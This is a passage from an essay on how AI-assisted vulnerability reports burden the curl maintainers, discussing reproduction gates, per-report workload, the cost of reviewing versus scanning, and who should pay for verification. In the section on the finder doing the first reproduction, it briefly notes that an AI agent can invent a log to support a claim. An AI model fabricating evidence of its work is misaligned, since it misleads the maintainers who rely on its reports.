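If 800 of the 1,000 candidates were real flaws instead, the same strict gate would accept 560 of them and two false claims. It would save 44% of the hours but lose 240 real flaws. Strict gates therefore become harder to justify as agents improve. The recent curl reports are closer to this case, at least if any bug counts as real.

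The missed flaws are also unlikely to be random. If the gate confirms crashes reliably but access-rule flaws poorly, most of the 30 it loses may be access-rule flaws. A team that reads only the findings the gate accepts could keep fixing memory errors and wrongly conclude that its access rules were sound.

### The work after the gate

Stenberg wrote in September 2025 that curl was receiving three or four security reports a week. By late May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). About ten a day arrived over one weekend in October and the days that followed. Sorting them took most of the week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

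At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, ten reports a day would mean 15 to 120 hours of work a day for a team of seven. That estimate dates from when most reports were false, and credible reports take longer. The October slides give "hours to days" as the time to assess one, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Maintainers can close a report about a function that does not exist as soon as they have looked for the function. If the bug is real, they have to assess and patch it, find out which release introduced it, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. A reproduction gate helps confirm that the bug exists but does little to reduce the rest of this work.

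The team spent days on Anthropic's November findings, even though they all came with reproducers. Stenberg said a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Shorter reports would save some of that time, which more checking beforehand can't do.

The curl project cannot simply ignore minor findings. If it refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will assign one (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Since 26 October the project has instead asked people to report low and medium-severity problems publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes to spread it among more people. Public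 reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before a fix is released.

Serious findings still turn up among the trivial ones. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the curl project brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw and planned to fix 21 others in the same version. A month later, the next release already had 18 CVEs pending, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, described finding room for new development as a challenge.

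### Who should pay

Stenberg's October slides quote an estimate by the security vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review. A stranger who scans curl pays only for the scan and leaves the review to the maintainers, so the stranger has little financial reason to send fewer reports.

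There is a strong argument for having the finder do the first reproduction, because the finder already has the environment in which the effect appeared and only the finder can decide not to send a weak claim. The cost is also modest. Ullah and colleagues paid an average of $2.77 for each known vulnerability they reproduced, so trying 1,000 candidates might cost around $3,000, or somewhat more if failed attempts run longer. If the recipient does this work instead, Dang and colleagues' figures suggest that each flaw will take an expert several hours.

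The recipient can't rely on the finder's word, however, since an agent can invent a log. The recipient has to rerun the package, but if the package is complete, this should take minutes of a person's time. Recipients can also automate part of the assessment. Mjolnir has a mode that skips the search for new bugs and puts the claims in an outside report through the usual review and tests. The maintainers supply their own threat model, which an outsider may not know, but they also have to pay for the language model.

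Requiring every finder to supply a working proof would be unfair to some. A customer who sees another customer's invoice on the screen has found a serious flaw, but may not know how to write a script that demonstrates it. The rule makes more sense for senders of automated reports, who can spread the effort of building a check over thousands of findings. An individual could send an unverified report and explain why no proof is available.

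Neither arrangement pays for the judgement needed afterwards. Stenberg would like companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts so the project can hire more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change. Some maintainers already sell such contracts, and *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) gives their duty to those customers as one reason not to ignore reports.

When research is expensive, whoever makes the finding has to pay for most of the checking, because few reviewers could afford to repeat a long training run. A laboratory that spends a month training a model can save copies of it along the way for little extra money. A reviewer can then test a few of those copies in an afternoon, whereas recreating them later would mean paying for another month of training.
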